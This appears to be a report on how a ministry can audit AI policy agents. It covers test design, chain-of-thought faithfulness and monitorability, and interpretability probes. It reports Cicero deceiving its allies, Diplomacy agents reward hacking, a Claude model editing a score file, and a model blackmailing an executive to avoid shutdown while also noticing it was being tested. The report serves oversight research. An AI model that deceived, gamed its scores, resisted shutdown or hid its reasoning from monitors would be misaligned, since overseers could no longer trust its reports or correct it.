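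The inspector can reduce the risk by making her tests resemble ordinary work, using the ministry's usual templates, long files with irrelevant pages, and the software officials use to send requests. She can also compare test results with the log. If the agent flags doubtful figures in 90% of test cases but only 40% of comparable real ones, the tests are misleading, whether or not the model recognised them.

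### Testing again after an update

The nuclear benchmark appeared less than 18 months after the 2025 one, from largely the same team, but the two have no model version in common. Jensen and colleagues say their findings apply to the specific versions they tested, not to whole model families. The gap between the two Llama models supports that caution, since they belonged to the same generation and differed mainly in size. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends making testing and auditing routine. CSIS researchers reran their own benchmark in April 2025 after DeepSeek released a new model, as *Hawkish AI?* describes.

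A ministry has reason to retest whenever the agent's model, instructions, document collection, tools or filters change, since any of these changes can alter its advice. The contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance, so that the inspector can run the new version and the preserved old one on the same scenarios. She can then apply the interval calculation from the country test to the results. A rise in hard-line advice from 18 in 100 runs to 30 in 100 would justify more tests before the ministry switches, but it wouldn't by itself establish a large change.

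The inspector should keep some scenarios secret from the vendor. The 2025 team withheld its full dataset because it planned to test later models, and a model trained on the questions could give misleading results. The nuclear team published its scenarios, prompts and answers, which lets others check the work but makes the questions less reliable for testing future models. A ministry can share one set of scenarios with the vendor to help it fix problems, and keep another set for acceptance tests only. A vendor that hosts the model can see the tests, so the inspector will have to replace some of the secret scenarios each year.

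The computing cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 and $250 to test a model over 20 full games of Diplomacy. Experts' time is scarcer, so after a small update the inspector could rerun the automatic checks on every scenario and ask officials to read only the answers that changed.

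## Checking whether the written reasoning explains the advice

When an official asks why the tariff agent changed its advice, the easiest place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. For a tariff offer, it may run to several pages, listing the protected products, adding up lost revenue and comparing three offers before settling on a dairy tariff of 4%. Anyone in the ministry can read it, unlike the model's activations. The chain of thought's value to an auditor depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the output.

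### Why the text is evidence at all

A language model does one round of calculations for each word, and results from late in a round can reach the earlier stages only through the text written so far. The model therefore has to use that text as a scratchpad for a long chain of steps that depend on one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty people from AI companies, universities and research institutes, uses this constraint as the basis of its case for reading the text.

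Models can't do some tasks without the scratchpad, while on others they merely tend to reason in writing. The tariff agent probably needs the text to add up lost revenue across forty products, so it likely used the figures written there. It may not need written steps to choose between two offers. The model could settle on 4% in a single round and then generate arguments for it, and the written reasoning would look much the same.

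Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look respectable. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that wrote "Let's hack", or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to. A sentence like that in the tariff log would be strong evidence of a problem. Its absence would be much weaker evidence of good conduct, because the reasoning may leave out what drove the answer or justify a choice the model had already made.

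### What planted hints revealed

Researchers measure omissions by planting something in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this with two models in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises their results and applies a similar design to 12 downloadable models.

In Young's version, each model answers a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young treats the hint as the cause and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, their reasoning still mentioned doing so less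 than 2% of the time.

Young tested models on 498 questions in 41,832 runs. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included a hint. Another language model, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

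| Hint added to the question | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

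The hints with the lowest acknowledgment rates most resemble the contents of a ministry's files. "We offered 4% in the last round" resembles the hint about an earlier answer, and "the minister favours a quick deal" resembles the professor's opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Ordinary political guidance would look helpful, so its influence may be among the hardest to find in the written reasoning.

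The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Changing only the judging method can also change how the models rank. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). For the professor's opinion, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor while the main judge asked whether the reasoning relied on him. Young had no hand-labelled sample to show which method was more accurate. A ministry should therefore ask a vendor how it counted disclosures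 before comparing its rate with another vendor's.

By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so the answers may have been too short to include reasons. Either way, an inspector should work from the logged reasoning, if the ministry stored it, rather than from the finished memo.

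Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted sentences in the reasoning of three models, which then continued as if they had written them. One sentence told the model to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Without such sentences, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With them, it appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and in 7% and 14% of those from two Qwen models. This is good evidence that the written reasoning can affect the answer.

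The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The planted reason appeared in 35.3% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, 70.9% of the larger Qwen model's and 14.2% of the smaller one's. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 17.9%. Many replies gave respectable reasons instead, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. DeepSeek-R1's true rate may be higher, because the paper reports a follow-up for every run with a planted sentence, which would include runs where Einstein stayed on the list. But even with the best result, an inspector would get a false account in more than a quarter of cases.

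### Planting a consideration in the tariff file

The inspector can run the same kind of test on the ministry's own agent. She picks a consideration that could plausibly sway the advice but shouldn't decide it, such as "the minister hopes to announce a deal before the party conference". The test then has five steps:

1. Define a change in advance, for example a dairy tariff at least two percentage points lower than in the original recommendation.
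2. Run 200 invented tariff files through the agent without the sentence.
3. Run the same files with the sentence and count the recommendations that changed.
4. Have two officials read the reasoning separately and mark whether it gives the minister's hope as a reason for the offer. Merely repeating the sentence doesn't count.
5. Run the files without the sentence once more, to see how many recommendations change by chance.

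Suppose that 60 of the 200 recommendations change and that 24 of the 60 explanations say why. Then

disclosure rate = changed recommendations whose reasoning gives the cause ÷ all changed recommendations = 24 ÷ 60 = 40%

Someone who read only the text would miss the other 36. With so few cases, the rate is uncertain (95% interval about 28% to 52%).

Step 5 can change the result considerably. If 15 recommendations fall by two points between the two runs *without* the sentence, chance probably accounts for about 15 of the 60 changes. The sentence then caused about 45, and the disclosure rate is closer to 24 ÷ 45, or 53%. Young's models ran at temperature zero, which reduces chance changes, but a ministry's agent probably won't run at that setting.

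The officials should also read the reasoning in the 140 cases where the advice stayed the same. Suppose it gives the minister's hope as a reason in 14 of them:

| | Reasoning gives the minister's hope as a reason | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice changed | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Advice stayed the same | 14 | 126 | 140 |

The inspector can now work out how much she learns from the written reasoning behind a real offer. Before reading it, she puts the chance that the minister's hope changed the advice at 30%. If the reasoning gives that hope as a reason, the chance rises to 24 in 38, or 63%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 36 in 162, or 22%. With these numbers, she learns much more from finding the reason in the text than from not finding it.

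The test covers only considerations that someone thought to plant. It also requires the full reasoning, which some vendors withhold. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because those models' reasoning is not public. A ministry that uses a closed model should secure access to the full reasoning in its contract, since a vendor's summary could omit the sentence the inspector is looking for.

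### Comparing meanings instead of words

Deciding whether the tariff agent's advice changed takes some care. The agent can propose the same tariff in two memos that differ in every sentence, or very different tariffs in two memos that differ by a single digit. Comparing option numbers can also mislead, because "option 2" might mean delay in one file and acceptance in the next.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing what actions mean. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The researchers then ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 means facing the animal. A method that tracks words makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose it before. The paper's method labels the original choice "cautious" and makes the cautious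 options more likely.

The method also addresses a question that the planted sentence leaves open. The 200 files show how often the minister's hope changes the agent's advice, but parliament will ask about one offer. The agent made a cautious offer that day, and parliament wants to know what it would have offered without the sentence. Its choice depended partly on chance, and the cautious offer is a clue to how chance fell in that run. The method labels the real offer and estimates which chance factors could have led to that label. It then applies those factors to the altered file, which gives a probability for each label, and spreads these probabilities over the possible offers:

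P′(a) = Σ P′(y) × P(y | a) × P(a) / P(y)

Here a is an offer, y is a label, and the sum runs over all labels. P is a probability in ordinary runs of the altered file, and P′ is the same probability adjusted for the real offer. For example, ordinary runs without the sentence might produce a generous offer A 50% of the time, a cautious offer B 30% of the time and a cautious offer C 20% of the time. If the real offer was cautious, the earlier steps might raise the probability of a cautious label from 50% to 80%. B then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5, or 48%, C has 32%, and A has the remaining 20%.

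The auditor needs only samples of the model's answers, not access to its internals. But the result assumes that the same chance factors would have operated in the altered case, and nobody can check this by running the agent again. The evidence also comes from small models, including GPT-2-XL from 2019. In one test, the researchers altered that model so that its short biographies shifted from men to women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the word-level one. When a language model devised the categories, the figures were 12% and 38%. The measure favours their method somewhat, because they designed the method to keep the category stable.

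A ministry could adopt the labels now and wait to reconstruct single decisions until someone has tested that method on larger models. Trade officials would define a few categories, such as "cuts a protected tariff" or "asks for something in return", and the inspector would compare those.

### Cicero and the record of its intentions

A chain of thought mixes a plan with the arguments for it. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that played the board game Diplomacy against people, kept its plan separate. A planning module chose the moves Cicero intended to make, and a dialogue model then wrote messages to the other players based partly on those moves. Other software filtered the drafts, in part to conceal hostile plans, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). An auditor could in principle look up the moves Cicero intended when it wrote each message, but not the reasons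 for them.

Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived its allies. *AI Deception* (2023) accuses it of premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. In one game, Cicero played France and conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that France was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany that the two countries were ready to attack. In another case, it broke an agreement by attacking Russia.

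Cicero's developers tried to prevent this. They excluded deceptive examples from the training data and aimed for dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* accepts that they wanted an honest system but still classes Cicero as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system leads others to believe, regardless of what the system's makers intended.

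*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) offers a way to sort individual cases. It compares a player's initial intentions, the intentions expressed in messages and the final orders. Applied to a log of Cicero's plans, the comparison would separate cases that look alike to the disappointed ally:

| Plan when the message went out | Message | Final order | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the ally | Promises support | Attack | The promise was false when Cicero sent it. |
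| Support the ally | Promises support | Attack | The plan changed later. The auditor should check whether Cicero told the ally. |
| Support the ally | Promises support | An invalid order | Cicero tried to keep the promise and failed. |

This could settle the charge of premeditation, which holds if the plan already included the attack on England when Cicero sent its reassurances. The promise tests by Duffy and colleagues could not determine this because they compared only messages and orders.

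Even with the log, auditors would have to decide what counts as deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts an undisclosed change of plan as deception, even without any intent to deceive, because the ally acts on a false belief. A planner that recalculates after each message could make every promise in line with its current plan and still break many of them. Each log entry would look innocent, but its allies would be right not to trust it. The dialogue model may also write something that doesn't match the plan it received, in which case the dialogue model needs fixing and the planner may not.

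A ministry could use this design for its letters. One component would choose the offer and write it as a short list of tariffs and conditions, another would draft the letter from that list, and the system would log the list and the letter. Ordinary software could then catch a letter that promised more than the list contained. The inspector would still have to find out why the first component chose that offer. If that component is a language model, its written reasoning may not faithfully explain the choice.

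### How far to rely on the reasoning

Much of the debate is about monitorability, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Reasoning that omits half the factors behind a tariff offer may still reveal that the agent is about to send the negotiating mandate to the other side. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

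Korbak and colleagues see the chain of thought as a valuable but fragile way to monitor models. They want developers to use it as one layer of protection among several, measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored, and publish the results. They warn that this way of monitoring could be lost if heavier reinforcement learning makes the text drift away from readable English, if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good, or if new designs let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

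Some developments since then support the concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability fell from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra itself than by the precedent, since other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the Korbak paper, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

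Others doubt that monitoring deserves so much weight even while the text is readable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned the reliance on both interpretability and monitorability because "detection is not prevention". This objection is strongest when an agent acts on its own. If the tariff agent can only submit drafts, a reader who spots a problem can stop the offer before it is sent. The doubters have a better case against treating harmless-looking reasoning as proof of safety. Korbak and colleagues agree with them on this point, warning that a model may do harmful reasoning in its activations while the text looks benign.

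The two sides also share an interest in how developers train models to write their reasoning. If an automated grader rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, a model can learn to leave out any sign of misbehavior while still misbehaving. To address this risk, OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

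Companies have found the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected two earlier models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

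A ministry's logs don't cover training, so the contract should require the vendor to report any training in which graders saw the reasoning, including cases where this happened by mistake and was discovered after delivery. Each report would be a reason to repeat the planted-sentence test. Korbak and colleagues stop short of recommending that developers show the reasoning to all users, because this could create pressure to train it to look safe. Giving an inspector confidential access carries less of that risk, provided the vendor doesn't use her findings to train the reasoning.

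## Examining the model's internal activity

If the tariff agent's written reasoning leaves out the minister's hope for a quick deal, the model's activations may still contain traces of it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every word or word fragment it processes. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, and a single unit in the network usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

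### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one fact from the model's activations. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the model registers a deadline. She records the list of activations, x, for each of 500 files with a deadline and 500 without. A program then finds weights w that make the score w · x high for the first group and low for the second. A high score on a new file suggests that the model has registered a deadline.

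She has to decide beforehand what to look for. A high score also doesn't establish that the deadline affected the recommendation, because the model may carry the information without using it. To find out, she has to change the activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require her to choose a concept first. It is a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once:

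z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are numbers fixed when the autoencoder is trained, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry in z gives the strength of one feature. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but an example with two activations, x = (3, 1), and four features shows the arithmetic:

| Feature | Row of W | b | Wx + b | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
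| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The autoencoder then approximates x using the active features. If each unit of feature 1 contributes (1, 0.5) and each unit of feature 4 contributes (1, 0), the result is 2 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (1, 0) = (3, 1), which equals x exactly. Training reduces the error in this approximation while penalising the total of z, which pushes most features to zero.

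The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages where feature 1 is strongest and proposes a label such as "deadlines". The label is a guess, because the feature may respond to dates of any kind.

### Reading Diplomacy games through a second model

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how a negotiating agent changed during training. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B to play the board game Diplomacy in two runs, one successful and one with little improvement. Each run had 25 rounds of 128 games. Together, the runs produced 6,400 trajectories, which are full records of the agent's messages, private notes and tool calls. Most of the analysis used 900 trajectories from the successful run.

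The researchers fed Qwen's transcripts to a different model, Google's Gemma 3, and applied an autoencoder with 262,000 features to the activations from Gemma's middle layer. They did not examine Qwen's own activations, so the features describe how Gemma represents the text and cannot reveal a motive that left no trace in what Qwen wrote or did. However, an inspector could apply the same method to the ministry's logs with a downloadable model, without the vendor's permission.

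The researchers measured each feature's strength in the agent's own text and checked whether it rose or fell over training. A language model described the most promising features and rated from 1 to 5 how much each revealed about the agent's behaviour. The researchers dropped features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the rest by meaning. One group combined four features, including "empire" and "royal titles", and led to the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona.

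For comparison, the team had one language model summarise the games and another propose hypotheses from the summaries. They also tested hypotheses based on single features.

The main test was whether a hypothesis helped three language-model judges decide which of two short excerpts came from later in training. The judges answered with and without the hypothesis, and the hypothesis passed if it improved their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Two further studies involved people. The table combines the results.

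| Source of the hypothesis | Helped the language-model judges | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it clear | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The advantage of grouping features looks real, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals are roughly 74% to 96% for grouped features, 26% to 66% for single features and 8% to 48% for summaries, so the last two could be equally good. The paper's examples of single-feature and summary hypotheses also all miss the 5% significance threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its count of nine single-feature and three summary hypotheses that pass.

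### Why highly rated explanations misled people

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy software rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each hypothesis was easy to apply to new examples and whether it was worth exploring. The summaries scored highest on both questions, perhaps because they described strategy over a whole game, such as growing deception or greater risk-taking.

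The second study had 32 volunteers do the same task as the language-model judges. Each volunteer compared five pairs of excerpts without help, then again with a hypothesis. Of the 18 hypotheses tested, 10 lowered accuracy. The best hypothesis concerned possessive language about territory ("your area" and "my area"), and people who received it chose correctly every time, compared with 48% without help. But a hypothesis that the agent increasingly used diplomacy to hide planned attacks reduced accuracy to 25%, well below chance.

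One explanation is that a hypothesis can be true of a whole training run but not help a reader judge an excerpt of 250 tokens (word fragments). To recognise deception, a reader has to compare a promise with the orders that follow, and a short excerpt may contain only the promise. A reader told to look for deception may then pick the message that sounds more cunning, whichever stage of training it came from.

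The behaviour may also be absent from the excerpts. The agent switched languages more often as training went on, and knowing this raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered people's accuracy by 28. Several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis could not help them judge those pairs.

Volunteers may also have misread the direction of change. The three hypotheses about behaviour that became rarer scored 25%, 20% and 0%. A volunteer who spotted a tool error could easily have chosen that excerpt as the later one, although the hypothesis implied it was the earlier one. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and the study did not test it.

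The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. If people gave about half of the 277 answers without help, only about eight answers remain for each hypothesis. The study also measures every change from the same 48% baseline, even though some pairs were probably harder than others. It is stronger evidence that expert approval doesn't guarantee usefulness than that any particular hypothesis is harmful.

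A ministry could run a similar trial before relying on an explanation tool. The inspector would give officials pairs of memos, with one memo in each pair based on an outdated customs table, and ask them to identify that memo with and without the tool's explanation. If officials did no better with the explanation, the ministry should not count it as a safeguard, however convincing they found it.

### An early warning and a side effect of the reward

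Yan and colleagues also compared the successful training run with the one that stalled. The two earned similar rewards until round 9, but from round 6 a classifier using 20 features could tell which run a game came from. It scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and came close to 1 after round 9.

Most of this signal came from a single feature, which corresponded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned to use this tool correctly. The feature gave about three rounds' warning and showed the developers a problem they could fix. But the researchers already knew which run had failed, and they had only one successful run and one failed run. Once someone knows to look for these tool calls, ordinary software can count them at lower cost.

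The agent earned 1 point for gaining a supply centre, a territory that counts towards winning, and 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase. It began sending duplicate messages, an example of *reward hacking*, or collecting reward without doing what the designers wanted. More surprisingly, it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, apparently because the habit had spread to a similar action. A keyword search confirmed both kinds of duplication.

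If a vendor rewarded a tariff agent during training for each source it cited, the agent might pad its bibliographies, and perhaps other parts of its memos. An inspector who knows the reward formula can look for behavior like this, so the contract should require the vendor to describe the formula.

The researchers tested whether the behaviours they had found were useful to an agent. They gave an untrained version of Qwen descriptions and examples of ten of these behaviours, and its average score rose by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports ten games with this information and ten without, but its test statistic of 2.91 fits 20 games in each condition. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, ten games in each condition would give a statistic of about 2.1, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

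### A plan inside a puzzle-playing network

Researchers have to examine and alter a system's activations to find out whether it forms a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a network trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or explicit model of the game.

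At each of its three layers, the network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers trained probes on these numbers to predict whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the visible board. The probes trained on the network's numbers did far better, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the answers.

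The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

The researchers then changed the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the player normally took the short one. To the numbers for each square on the short route they added the probe's pattern for "never step here", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for stepping that way. In symbols, the change was

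g′ = g + w

where g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's pattern. In 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, the player took the long route and solved the puzzle. Adding random patterns of similar size produced this result in 28% to 34% of levels. A similar change made the player push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

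Without the random patterns as a control, an auditor who disturbed a network and saw the expected change in a third of cases might wrongly conclude that she had found the plan.

Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their interventions are strong evidence that the plans affect the network's actions. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network appeared to abandon a blocked route. Sokoban made the plans easier to find, since the researchers could guess that a plan would specify a direction for each square. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a trade negotiation.

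### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models plan in at least one simple setting. The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

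When researchers suppressed the model's "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit" instead and changed words in the middle of the line to fit. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity as it completed 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the example where they tested each position separately, the change affected the output only when they made it at the line break.

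Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the method may have missed the plan. More generally, they say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 downloadable models and altered the planned rhyme across them by adding a pattern to the activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested. But replacing activations with those from another run showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

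These results may be compatible. Adding a strong signal shows that a model can respond to it, while replacing the normal signal tests whether the model depends on it. For the tariff agent, a probe could detect the minister's deadline, and an artificially strong deadline signal could change the offer, even if the deadline did not affect the original advice.

### Finding words the model has not written

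A more recent technique lists words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

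J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = UJh

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, h_final is the list at the last layer, and U is the model's table of numbers for converting h_final into a score for each word. The readout is the set of highest-scoring words.

For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the readout in the middle layers included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

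The researchers also repeated the rhyme experiment with Sonnet 4.5, which was about to end a line with "coming fight". When they replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned final word had affected the word before it.

The readout can also reveal conduct relevant to an audit. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant who could blackmail an executive planning to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. The researchers then removed the patterns for a set of words associated with being tested. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

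The inspector could ask the vendor to repeat some of her invented tariff cases with those patterns removed. Sonnet 4.5 still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs altered this way, so awareness of the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

The J-lens reads out single words or fragments, so a concept such as "most-favoured-nation clause" may not show up clearly. It ranks words by score but doesn't show how the ideas relate, and some readouts make no sense to people. It also misses some of the model's processing. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the text. They caution that a well-practised bad habit might go undetected in the same way, and they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the lens.

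### What to ask a vendor

An official can already ask a vendor which internal checks it ran on the exact version the ministry uses, including those that found nothing. For each probe, the vendor should give the rates of missed cases and false alarms on new files that resemble the ministry's. If the vendor claims that a feature caused some behaviour, it should describe what it changed in the model, how that affected the output, and how a random change of the same size affected it.

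In the planted-sentence test, 60 of 200 recommendations changed when the file mentioned the minister's hope for an early announcement. The ministry can also ask the vendor to run the same files again, weaken the internal pattern linked to that hope, and count how many of the 60 return to the original tariff. If 40 did, compared with 8 after a random change, this would be good evidence that the hope influenced the advice through that pattern, at least in those files. The vendor would also have to check that the weakened model still calculated correctly, since a damaged model can change its advice for other reasons.

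Only the vendor or an auditor with deep access can examine a closed model's internal activity. Probes and autoencoders require the model's activations, the experiments require permission to alter them, and building a J-lens requires the weights or an equivalent service from the vendor. Once the J-lens is built, using it to read an activation takes little computation. A ministry that runs a downloadable model can do all of this itself if its staff have the skills. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model, and Google has published autoencoders for Gemma 3. Access alone doesn't guarantee results. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the tools that read activations did not beat the best tool that relied only on questioning the model.

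No current method can extract a complete policy plan from a model and show why each step is there. The experiments above covered only a route across 64 squares, the end of a line of verse and a question with one hidden step. A negotiating strategy may run to hundreds of pages over several months, and an agent keeps much of it in saved notes and retrieved files, outside its activations at any given moment. Its priorities can also change as the other side responds. If "dairy", "deadline" and "concession" appeared in a readout, an inspector still wouldn't know whether the deadline had caused the concession or the agent had considered that trade and rejected it. The inspector can get a more useful answer by choosing one decision, such as the dairy tariff, and testing one suspected cause at a time.

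## Auditing models that recommend economic policy

Unlike most negotiating agents, economic models have an explicit formula for what they should maximise or predict. An inspector can recalculate the formula, change it and see whether the advice changes, often without looking at the model's activations. It is harder to establish that the economy in the simulation, or in the past data, resembles the one in which the policy will apply.

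### How the AI Economist learns a tax schedule

The AI Economist, a research project at the software company Salesforce, uses reinforcement learning to design income taxes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which workers of differing skill move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn income. A separate program, the planner, acts as the government.

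The researchers fixed the income brackets, and the planner chooses a tax rate for each one. All workers face the same schedule of rates. A neural network sets the rates from public information, including each worker's position, income and resources. It has no access to workers' skills or to how much they dislike working.

Training happens on two levels. On the lower level, each worker tries different actions and learns which ones leave it better off after tax. On the upper level, the planner tries different tax rates, and its reward depends on the equality and output that result after the workers respond. Training is unstable because the workers adapt to each change in rates, and the planner then adapts to them. For example, a worker who has learned to build houses at a tax rate of 20% may earn more by doing something else at 60%. Zheng and colleagues made training more stable by making the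 task harder in stages and by rewarding some randomness, so that neither the workers nor the planner settled on a strategy too early.

The planner's score multiplies two numbers:

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is one minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 0 if one worker has everything and 1 if all have the same.

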